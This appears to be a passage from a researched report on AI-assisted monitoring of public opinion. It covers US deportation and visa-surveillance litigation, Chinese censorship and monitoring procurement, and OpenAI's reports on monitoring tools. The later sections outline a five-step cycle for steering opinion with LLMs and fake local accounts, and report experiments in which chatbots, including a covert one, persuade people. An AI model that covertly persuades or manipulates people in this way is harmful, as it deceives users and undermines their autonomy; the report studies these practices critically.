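Young found that this met the test. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, these professors belonged to the group that the government had claimed a right to detain and deport. He admitted that it was "somewhat speculative" whether they would be put on the lists HSI used, but thought they could reasonably fear that any article or protest might put them there. Officials had publicised the arrests widely, which frightened the professors and helped them establish standing.

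On 30 September 2025 Young ruled for the plaintiffs. He found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had picked out a few pro-Palestinian noncitizens for public deportation to frighten the rest into silence, but had not set out to deport them all. He based this on "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require. He did not accept that the threats alone violated the Constitution, because officials had not aimed them at the plaintiffs in particular.

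In his order of 22 January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* describes this as an order to stop arresting the association's members over their advocacy. Its lawyers state more exactly in their appeal brief that Young refused the injunction they had requested and instead imposed a "sanction", which nobody had asked for, meant to let members quickly challenge any change to their immigration status.

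The appeals court suspended that sanction, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page kept by the Knight Institute, the legal centre at Columbia University that represents the plaintiffs. Both sides have appealed. The plaintiffs want the injunction and a ruling that the threats were also unlawful. The government filed its last brief, *Government's Response and Reply* (Knight Institute, 2026), on 29 October, and by late November the court had not set a date for argument.

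A second court went further in August 2026, when Judge Noël Wise held that deporting foreign students over their speech was unconstitutional (Spitalniak 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The ruling covers the provisions of immigration law that Rubio had relied on, according to *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used in its speech-based*, an announcement by the free speech group FIRE.

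People facing deportation may fare worse in court than associations that sue on their members' behalf. In January 2026 an appeals court ordered the dismissal of Khalil's own suit, holding that he had to take his objections through the immigration courts first.

### The government's answer

Government witnesses denied at trial that any ideological deportation policy existed. William Kanellis, a Justice Department lawyer, called it a product of the plaintiffs' imagination, according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. After the ruling, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "violent riots and student harassment are not protected speech". Violent riots are not protected, but Öztürk's file contained no record of rioting or harassment.

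Rubio mainly argues that nobody has a right to a visa, and that officials may revoke one if they learn the holder has done something that would have led them to refuse it had they known beforehand. The law gives him considerable support. He or a consular officer may revoke a visa at any time, and the provision contains no exception for speech. The Supreme Court has long deferred to the government on immigration. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) it allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members, and it has never expressly overruled the decision.

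Rubio's argument is weaker for people who already live in the country, whom the courts protect more than applicants abroad, and weaker still for permanent residents. To deport them on foreign policy grounds for lawful beliefs or statements, the secretary must personally find that a compelling national interest is at stake. When a court asked for earlier uses of this power, it received four examples, all from the 1990s and none about speech inside the United States. Armstrong warned Rubio in writing that judges would probably examine the decisions closely. Young also distinguished *Harisiades*, in which Congress had examined a particular organisation and concluded that it advocated violent revolution.

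The other argument is national security. "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11," Armstrong testified. Officials might reasonably accept many false alarms, since one missed attacker can do far more harm than one wrongly revoked visa, but only if the files help to find attackers. Armstrong noted in the memos on Khalil, Chung and Mahdawi that DHS had identified no other ground for deporting them, such as material support for terrorism. HSI had also taken analysts off counterterrorism work to write the files. Young took no position on that choice, but an agency that defends the programme on security grounds should take the lost counterterrorism work into account.

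### Account names on immigration forms

HSI needed Canary Mission because it had no list of protesters of its own. Immigration forms could give the government a much larger list that links legal names to social media accounts.

The State Department proposed in March 2018 to ask immigrant visa applicants about their social media use, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations*. Since 2019 nearly all visa applicants have had to list the account names they used over the previous five years. Critics objected that people would censor themselves. The department had responded to such worries in 2017, when it began asking a smaller group, by saying it would not use the answers to deny visas over political views. But in April 2025 Rubio listed doubts about an applicant's "political activities" and "views" among the reasons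 for refusing a visa.

In March 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that handles green cards and citizenship, proposed adding the question to its own forms. OIRA, the White House office that must approve government forms, had rejected a nearly identical plan in 2021 because DHS had not shown that the information would be useful. OIRA has now approved the new plan, and the Knight Institute is suing for records that might explain why.

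On 25 March 2025 Rubio also ordered consular officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and of people who already held visas. Two weeks later USCIS began treating antisemitic activity on social media as grounds for refusing applications. Student visa applicants must now make their accounts public, according to a Brookings report quoted in Schneier's *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance*. According to later reports, the State Department was planning to review more than 55 million visas. At that scale, software that wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand would produce about 55,000 false alarms.

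### UAW v. State Department

Three unions, representing car workers (UAW), communications workers (CWA) and teachers (AFT), sued in New York on 16 October 2025 to challenge the monitoring itself, with lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) published by EFF, they allege that the State Department and DHS use AI to search noncitizens' posts for views the government dislikes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they also allege that officials coerce people into silence by threatening immigration penalties for those views. This second allegation matters under *Laird* because monitoring alone would not give the unions standing to sue.

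The unions' evidence of harm is a survey of their members. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reports that, among respondents who knew of the programme, over 60% in the UAW and over 30% in the CWA said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among noncitizens who knew of it, the figures were over 80% in the UAW and over 40% in the CWA. EFF reports that members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration, and that one declined to report a wage theft claim.

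The percentages probably exaggerate the effect on the membership as a whole. They leave out everyone who had not heard of the programme, and worried members were more likely to know of it and to answer. The question also named the cause, which encourages people to blame it. The gap between citizens and noncitizens is stronger evidence, since citizens in the same union do not face deportation. But it cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of the arrests, which had been in the news for months.

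In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York asked the judge to dismiss the case on the government's behalf (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The unions replied in April (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026, also published by EFF). In May the unions were still arguing over standing and cited a new Supreme Court ruling to support their position, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The AI claims have not yet gone to trial.

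### Subpoenas for anonymous critics

Anonymity protects people from such penalties only while platforms keep their names private. In a suit filed on 16 November 2026, *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, four anonymous critics of ICE allege that federal prosecutors have issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to companies including Bluesky, X and Meta to identify such critics. Prosecutors call the effort "Investigation 18", according to Robinson's *Newsweek* report, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing on behalf of everyone whose identity prosecutors have sought or will seek in the investigation, and they want the court to stop it. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches.

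Unlike Tatum, these plaintiffs can point to a subpoena that compels a company to hand over a particular person's name, which shows that the government is interested in that person. But the subpoena also raises a new obstacle, because grand juries work in secret and courts usually presume that they act in good faith. According to ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), this will be the first case over such subpoenas to proceed in public.

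DHS maintains that it investigates credible threats and does not suppress speech. Prosecutors need to identify anonymous people who threaten to kill officers. The court will need to know what the 35 or more accounts posted, but the public filings do not yet establish that.

### How much people hold back

The professors and union members were reacting to arrests and threats as well as to monitoring. Researchers need a case where the public learned of surveillance but nobody was punished for what they read or wrote to find out whether monitoring alone silences people. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency in June 2013 came close to providing one.

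Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media, and tested whether the level and trend of views changed in June 2013. Views had been rising, to about 3 million a month, but fell to about 2.2 million within two months and were still below their earlier peak a year later. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same break.

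The study counted visits to encyclopaedia articles, which are legal to read, and did not rely on people reporting their own feelings, so it avoids the main weakness of a survey. It has other weaknesses, though. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to these pages just before the disclosures, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The counts also left out visits to Wikipedia's fast-growing mobile site and included readers in other countries. The comparison articles help correct for the missing mobile visits but not for the effect of the bombing. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a similar pattern in Google searches in 11 countries. After June 2013, people made fewer searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

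Experiments can isolate the cause, though they usually measure what people say they would do. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded a randomly chosen part of a sample of about 250 people that the government monitors the internet. All of them then read an invented Facebook post about US air strikes and said whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to do either mainly if they thought that most others disagreed with them and also considered surveillance justified. This effect is narrower than campaigners usually describe, and the sample was small.

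Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) reports a survey that asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would respond to several hypothetical situations. Respondents said that government surveillance and a legal notice addressed to them personally would deter them most. People answering hypothetical questions may overstate or understate how cautious they would be.

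Together these studies make it likely that monitoring alone changes what some people read and say, but they do not reliably measure the size of the effect. The trial evidence covers fewer people but shows a much larger effect on their speech, since Al-Ali and Nickel withdrew almost entirely from public debate. Young's finding that officials intended this result also weakens the government's claim that the professors' fear was self-inflicted.

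Self-censorship would also distort the government's own measurements. Suppose that 1,000 people post about a policy and 300 of them oppose it. If 100 of the opponents stop posting out of fear, measured opposition will fall from 30% to 22%, even if the classifier is perfectly accurate and nobody has changed their mind.

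## Public opinion monitoring in China

China's government relies on online posts to learn what people think, but it also deletes posts and punishes some of the people who write them. Self-censorship therefore affects its measurements all the time, not only after a wave of arrests.

Officials call what they monitor *yuqing*, usually translated as "public opinion". In ChinaFile's *Message Control* (2020), the literary scholar Perry Link explains the word as what people under the Communist Party's rule express about matters relevant to that rule. Unlike a pollster, an official in charge of yuqing has to act on opinion as well as measure it, because his superiors regard a burst of public anger as a danger. They call such a burst a "public opinion incident" and speak of "channelling" opinion, as engineers channel a river to prevent a flood.

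### What agencies buy

ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society in New York, studied the companies that sell public opinion monitoring. According to ChinaFile's *Methodology*, its researchers searched the central government's procurement website for words related to public opinion and online commenting. They found 3,108 notices posted between January 2007 and August 2020, of which 1,271 announced that a company had won the contract. Some purchases appear more than once, but the true total is probably higher, because some provinces post few notices and the authorities may have removed others. The notices are good evidence of what officials wanted and whom they hired, but not of how well the software worked.

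Propaganda departments awarded the most contracts for monitoring, followed by the police. Courts, prosecutors, hospitals, universities, tax offices and the Export-Import Bank of China also bought monitoring. Most of these buyers wanted to know what people were saying about them. The traffic police in Lanzhou, for example, asked for round-the-clock monitoring of the whole internet for mentions of their office. About 40 offices in Beijing each sought their own system, and agencies rarely share data.

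The State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged this patchwork in 2016, when it told agencies at all levels to set up ways of monitoring and responding to public opinion. Officials also have personal reasons to buy monitoring tools, because public complaints can end a career and the political system rewards those who keep bad news from Beijing. In Liucheng, a county in southern China, the propaganda department wanted software to rank the county's departments by how favourably the public viewed them.

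Some suppliers are private companies, such as Eefung in Changsha. Others are state-owned, including subsidiaries of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and of the news agency Xinhua. Much of what they sell resembles the social listening that companies buy to protect a brand, but a Chinese government client may also have the power to remove the posts it finds.

### From a warning to a response

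Buyers set demanding targets for speed and coverage.

| Buyer | Request |
|---|---|
| Police in Zherong county | Collect new posts within one minute, or three at most |
| Propaganda department of Liucheng county | Start "emergency warning and handling" within 15 minutes when a post matches a blacklist |
| Propaganda department of Shijingshan, a district of Beijing | Make early warnings at least 80% accurate |
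| Beijing traffic police | Provide at least three analysts for a 24-hour service, and 10 to 15 bulletins a day |
| Tianjin's disease control centre | Watch 5,000 "sensitive" accounts on Weibo, a platform similar to X |

If the accuracy target refers to precision, a supplier could meet it by warning only about obvious cases.

Buyers want warnings about many things besides a sudden rise in complaints. One office asked for alerts based on keywords, posts by influential users and websites with a history of trouble. It also wanted closer monitoring around anniversaries such as that of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The propaganda department in Fuzhou listed accidents, demonstrations, petitions, comments on city policy and "speech attacking the Party committee system". In Gansu province, the government wanted to know what people thought of individual leaders to protect the leaders' images.

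Suppliers also write reports, usually every day, week and month, and more often in a crisis. On 7 February 2020, a company called Warming High-Tech drafted one for the central authorities about Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan. Police had punished Li for "spreading rumours" about the new coronavirus, and he had died of it a few hours earlier. The company described widespread grief and indignation online. It recommended giving more help to the affected regions, responding promptly to people's demands and praising Li, but also finding and shutting down rumours and posts by hostile foreigners.

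The next step is *chuzhi*, or "handling", which Link explains as putting something in the place where it ought to be. Only some agencies can delete posts themselves. The Sichuan branch of China's internet emergency response centre wanted to delete them with one click. The national tax administration had to ask the central internet regulator to remove posts, so it wanted its contractor to collect the links to them.

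Agencies without the power to delete a post can bury it under other comments. In 2017 the Lanzhou traffic police planned to use Eefung's software to detect negative posts and dilute them with automatic replies and upvotes. In 2019 Beijing's high court asked for 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites, which would appear to belong to people in 40 cities, and for software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour. People whose posts are buried this way may never realise that anyone interfered.

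Companies have automated more of the work since then. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. Eefung advertises a tool that it says makes analysts more than ten times as efficient at writing reports. But the companies still need people. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, in which the most common pay range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Besides judging posts, reviewers often had to report new slang and the software's mistakes to its engineers.

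*AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), an outside test of a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others, found a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human censors, which suggests why companies still hire people for this work. It concluded that the system's main strength was sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. Such software can therefore be used to compile files on many individuals even if its censorship decisions are mediocre.

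### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

Large commercial models in China, including DeepSeek's, handle the country's minority languages poorly, mostly for economic reasons. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans in a population of 1.4 billion, and not all of them speak or read their group's language, so a company has little to gain from building an expensive model for so few customers. As a result, filters built for Chinese miss what millions of people post in other languages.

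The state is funding research to fill this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to work on minority-language analysis and "security governance". It develops LLMs in all four languages, and using them to analyse public opinion is one of its main research subjects. Its researchers collect posts from minority regions, including pictures, emoticons and videos, and work on detecting the sentiment they express. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would find topics, track them and issue warnings. The laboratory presents this as a way to maintain stability and ethnic unity against people who spread false information online.

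Mistakes in these languages could be especially harmful. The authorities in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, have arbitrarily detained large numbers of people and already use software that flags behaviour as suspicious. Labelled text is also scarcer in Uyghur than in Chinese, so a classifier would probably make more errors on Uyghur posts.

The laboratory also wants to use the platform abroad. More than a million people in Central Asia and Turkey speak Uyghur, and there are Tibetan speakers in India and Nepal. In its research plans, the laboratory treats China's minority regions and the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure, as a single field of work. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence similarly named language barriers in a 2022 white paper as an obstacle to counterterrorism, "maintaining stability"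 and the analysis of public opinion in neighbouring countries.

| Subject | Stated aim | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Minority-language LLMs | Support stability and development | In September 2025 China Mobile's Tibet branch sought help to move a Tibetan LLM to new servers |
| Monitoring minority-language posts | A platform that tracks topics and sentiment and issues warnings | Companies advertise for human reviewers who know Uyghur and Tibetan |
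| Monitoring people abroad | Apply the same platform to Belt and Road countries | No example in ASPI's report |

Ryan and colleagues write in their summary that the government is already testing some sentiment analysis in minority languages, but their case studies describe research goals, grants and partnerships, and give no example of the platform in operation. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial because China's information environment is closed. The job advertisements suggest that, for now, companies rely on people to read these languages.

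### The tools in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has seen more direct evidence of Chinese tools aimed at people abroad, because some of their promoters used ChatGPT. The company does not allow access from China, but users can hide their location. In February 2025 it announced that it had banned a group of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and worked during Chinese business hours. It called the group's operation "Peer Review".

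OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users who had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, it analysed posts on platforms including X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that these findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the claims, and people selling a product have reason to exaggerate.

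OpenAI saw no sign that the monitoring ran on its own models. One user asked ChatGPT to correct code that appeared to belong to the tool, and the model named most often in that code was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that people can run on their own computers.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a similar case. A user asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government body had used either tool.

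The requests continued in 2026. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

Banning these accounts deprived their users of help with copywriting, translation and programming, but it did not stop any monitoring that ran on Llama, because Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy or switch it off. Chinese open-weight models are just as easy to obtain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who said that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and that AI was used more widely for monitoring and profiling. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan an influence campaign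 against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

Small open models are good enough for some of this work. Gemma 4 roughly matched OpenAI's models on parliamentary speeches, though Mistral-7B, which is close in size to the Llama model, often failed to apply the written definitions it was given. An embassy looking for protest announcements could tolerate such errors if its staff read the results, but wrongly labelling an activist an extremist would do more harm.

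Bans are still worthwhile because they delay the operators. OpenAI's reports on them are also among the few public descriptions of how such tools are built and sold. But the company can catch only people who discuss surveillance with an American chatbot, and each report gives others a reason to stop doing so. Social media platforms have more influence because monitoring tools need posts, whichever model analyzes them. X or Reddit can restrict bulk collection, as Twitter did with Geofeedia, but operators can still copy public pages or buy data through intermediaries. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, has paid Western companies such as Meltwater for access to their data.

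### Do officials respond?

Monitoring could make an authoritarian government more responsive by drawing its attention to problems it can fix. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how this might work in China. Heavy censorship makes it harder for opponents to organise, but it also hides grievances from the government. The central government can keep the internet as a source of information by leaving it open enough for people to complain while blocking uses that threaten its rule.

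Kazakhstan's government, which combines formal elections with tight executive control, has promised since 2019 to be a "listening state". *Public opinion monitoring technologies* (Smailova, Kuzembayeva and colleagues, 2025) studied 72 of its policy decisions from 2020 to 2024 and counted the days between the first sign of public concern, such as a spike on social media, and an official response. The average fell from 37 days in 2020 to 18 in 2024, while the government's use of sentiment analysis rose from 9 deployments to 19.

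The correlation between the yearly figures is −0.996, but response time correlates almost as strongly with the calendar year (−0.994), so anything that grew steadily over those five years would look like the cause. The pandemic also began in the first of those years. Smailova and colleagues warn that their correlations do not prove causation.

Their sample also leaves out concerns that the government ignored, because it consists of decisions that the government took. A public statement could count as a response, so officials could have improved the average by issuing statements sooner. Smailova and colleagues use the term "data-responsive authoritarianism" for a system that appears responsive but gives citizens no more power. Some of the responses are still useful, such as when the authorities redesigned public transport routes after complaints on social media.

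### Fear in the data

People in China can usually complain about a bus route without much risk, but criticizing the country's leaders is more dangerous. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the effect of this on software the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less its software can learn from what they write.

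Henry Farrell, another political scientist, describes Yang's test in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that censorship software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Accuracy fell further in crises, when people write things they had previously kept to themselves. Training the software on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, made it significantly more accurate.

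Censorship can also affect a model before anyone trains it to classify posts. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared software that learned word associations from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with software that learned them from Chinese Wikipedia. The two programs associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action. A sentiment classifier built on the Baidu Baike version would start with an official slant on the political terms most important to its task.

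Yang measured how well software finds posts to censor. Self-censorship also lowers measured opposition, and it can hide a change of opinion completely. If $\pi$ is the true share of opponents, $s$ is the share of opponents who keep quiet, and all supporters post, then the measured share of opponents is

$$q = \frac{(1-s)\pi}{(1-s)\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that 40% of people oppose a policy and half of them keep quiet. The chart shows 25% opposition. If opposition rises to 50% within a year, but a crackdown silences two-thirds of the opponents, the chart still shows 25%, even though the number of opponents has grown by a quarter. Checking a hand-labelled sample would not reveal the problem, because the sample contains only what people posted.

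Deleting posts distorts these figures less if the software collects the posts first, as the police in Zherong hoped to do within a minute. The government's own comments may distort them more. If the Beijing court received its 30,000 accounts, other agencies' systems would probably have counted their posts as public opinion, since agencies rarely share data. Rankings like the one in Liucheng create a further problem, because a department can improve its score by having complaints buried instead of solving the problem that people complain about.

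Even with better data, a government would have to trade off false alarms against missed threats, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this has political costs. With a low threshold for flagging people, the authorities punish many harmless people and provoke anger. With a high one, they miss real opponents, who also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments therefore swing between tightening and loosening their controls.

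Under China's "zero covid" policy, local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy. Economic strain also contributed to the reversal. The episode shows that overly broad controls can provoke a backlash, but it is weaker evidence about software that predicts dissent, because officials designed the lockdowns to stop a virus.

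The dilemma is most serious when the state's errors are visible. A family put under a needless lockdown knows it has been harmed, but someone whose post is buried under automatic replies may think the public wasn't interested. Officials can therefore tolerate many more errors when burying posts than when arresting people. An authoritarian government also has less to fear from the innocent people it harms, because they cannot easily sue it or vote it out.

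Fear of monitoring can achieve some of what the software is meant to do. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos argues that much of AI's value to authoritarian leaders lies in the belief that it sees everything, which he calls a bluff. But people who believe this will post less of what they think, which makes the data worse. Rulers can tolerate that for a long time. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, mostly without such software, and it can still send officials to ask questions or commission private polls. Online monitoring is most useful to the party for tracking complaints about buses, hospitals and tax offices. It is least reliable for estimating how many people would turn against the party in a crisis, which matters most to its leaders.

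Posts from outside China could fill part of the gap, and tools such as Qianyue and the "probe" would collect them. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors examples of the coded language used in China. He also doubts that foreign posts can make up for what people in China leave unsaid, because political discussion on Weibo and WeChat, China's main messaging app, often sounds quite different. This is compatible with Yang's result, since posts from Twitter could make a model much better at recognising open criticism but still leave it unable to recognise a pun newly invented in China.

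## Using opinion data to steer opinion

Burying criticism under automatic replies, as some Chinese agencies planned to do, hides opinion without changing it. A more ambitious operator would use the same data to change people's minds. The health ministry that monitors posts about a hospital closure could work through five steps:

1. Measure the mood. Software scores the posts and finds that opposition is growing in two towns.
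2. Choose whom to address. The ministry picks out accounts in those towns that seem undecided.
3. Write the messages. An LLM drafts an argument about waiting times for one person and about taxes for another.
4. Publish. The ministry buys adverts, or runs hundreds of accounts that pretend to belong to local people.
5. Measure again. The ministry keeps the arguments that seem to have worked and drops the rest.

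The fear is that software can now repeat this cycle all day at little cost and improve each time. It can do all five tasks, but the evidence that they change opinion is much stronger for some than for others.

### Facebook's experiment on mood

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment Facebook ran on its own users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from their friends. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, any such post had a fixed chance of being hidden, set for that user at between 10% and 90%. Each group had its own control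 group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then measured the tone of what the users wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The largest effect size was 0.02, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Hiding positive posts affected how much people wrote more than it affected their tone, as they wrote 3.3% less.

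The experiment shows that a platform can very slightly shift the tone of its users' posts. It does not show that their feelings changed, because people may match their friends' tone out of politeness. It also did not test political opinions.

People outside Facebook could object to the experiment only because its results were published. Most of the controversy concerned consent. Kramer and his colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where the other two researchers worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A few weeks after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human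 subjects, and he stood by the decision to publish. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became famous for claiming that it could work out voters' personalities from their data and send them adverts to match. Much of the data came from a Facebook personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception.

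After her office searched Cambridge Analytica's premises, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported to a parliamentary committee in October 2020 that the company's methods were mostly well-known techniques using commonly available technology. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company advertised that it had 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought might be an exaggeration. Some of its own staff doubted the claims it made to clients.

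Denham's office investigated the use of personal data and did not measure whether the adverts changed any votes. The evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused people's data is therefore much stronger than any evidence that it persuaded them.

### How persuasive chatbots are

LLMs have made it much cheaper to write persuasive messages, and recent experiments have tested how well such messages work. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, text with a chatbot instructed to change their view, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation.

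Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues in this way (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues instead measured whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders, including four world champions in competitive debating (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks and instructed it to slip in political arguments (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

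| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 UK adults | Agreement rose by 8.3 points when the model was simply told to persuade, and by 10.6 when told to use facts and evidence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 UK adults | Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | 6,923 people | AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 more than the debaters |
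| Velez and colleagues, everyday use | 3,160 registered voters in three US states | Support for a policy moved about 1 percentage point after eight weeks of hidden persuasion and 21 after one openly persuasive conversation |

A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on people's opinions remained. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

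An operator can steer opinion without a leading model. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that appeared in the code of the Qianyue monitoring tool, shifted people's opinions by about 6 points. When the researchers added a program that chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, the shift rose to about 9 points, roughly the same as with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### What tailoring adds

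In the 2025 experiments, messages tailored to one person worked only slightly better than good messages written for everyone, which limits the value of data on individuals. The researchers gave some models each person's initial opinion and their reasons for holding it. They trained others on this information and nine further details, including age, ideology and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. The models also had better data than a monitoring system would, because people had described their own views, which a monitoring system would have to guess from posts.

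Tailoring messages to their audience may have more effect on some topics than on others. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which opinion on an immigration policy moved clearly only when the researchers did this. An experiment with a single conversation also cannot show what a system might do with months of knowledge about someone.

A campaign may gain more from choosing whom to contact than from refining its wording. In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore benefit from a list of supporters who have not yet acted, which stance detection can supply. Errors in the list would matter little to the campaign, since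 contacting an opponent by mistake usually just wastes a message.

### Reaching an audience

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues also paid their participants, but let them choose the subject. For eight weeks, whenever it could do so naturally, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and because the chatbot could bring it up in conversations about work and money.

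Openings to mention basic income were still rare. After five weeks only a third of these participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen one. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

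A company could give stronger instructions, but its users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and 1% of voters have one, national opinion moves by 0.1 points. That could decide an extremely close election but would not change the result of most.

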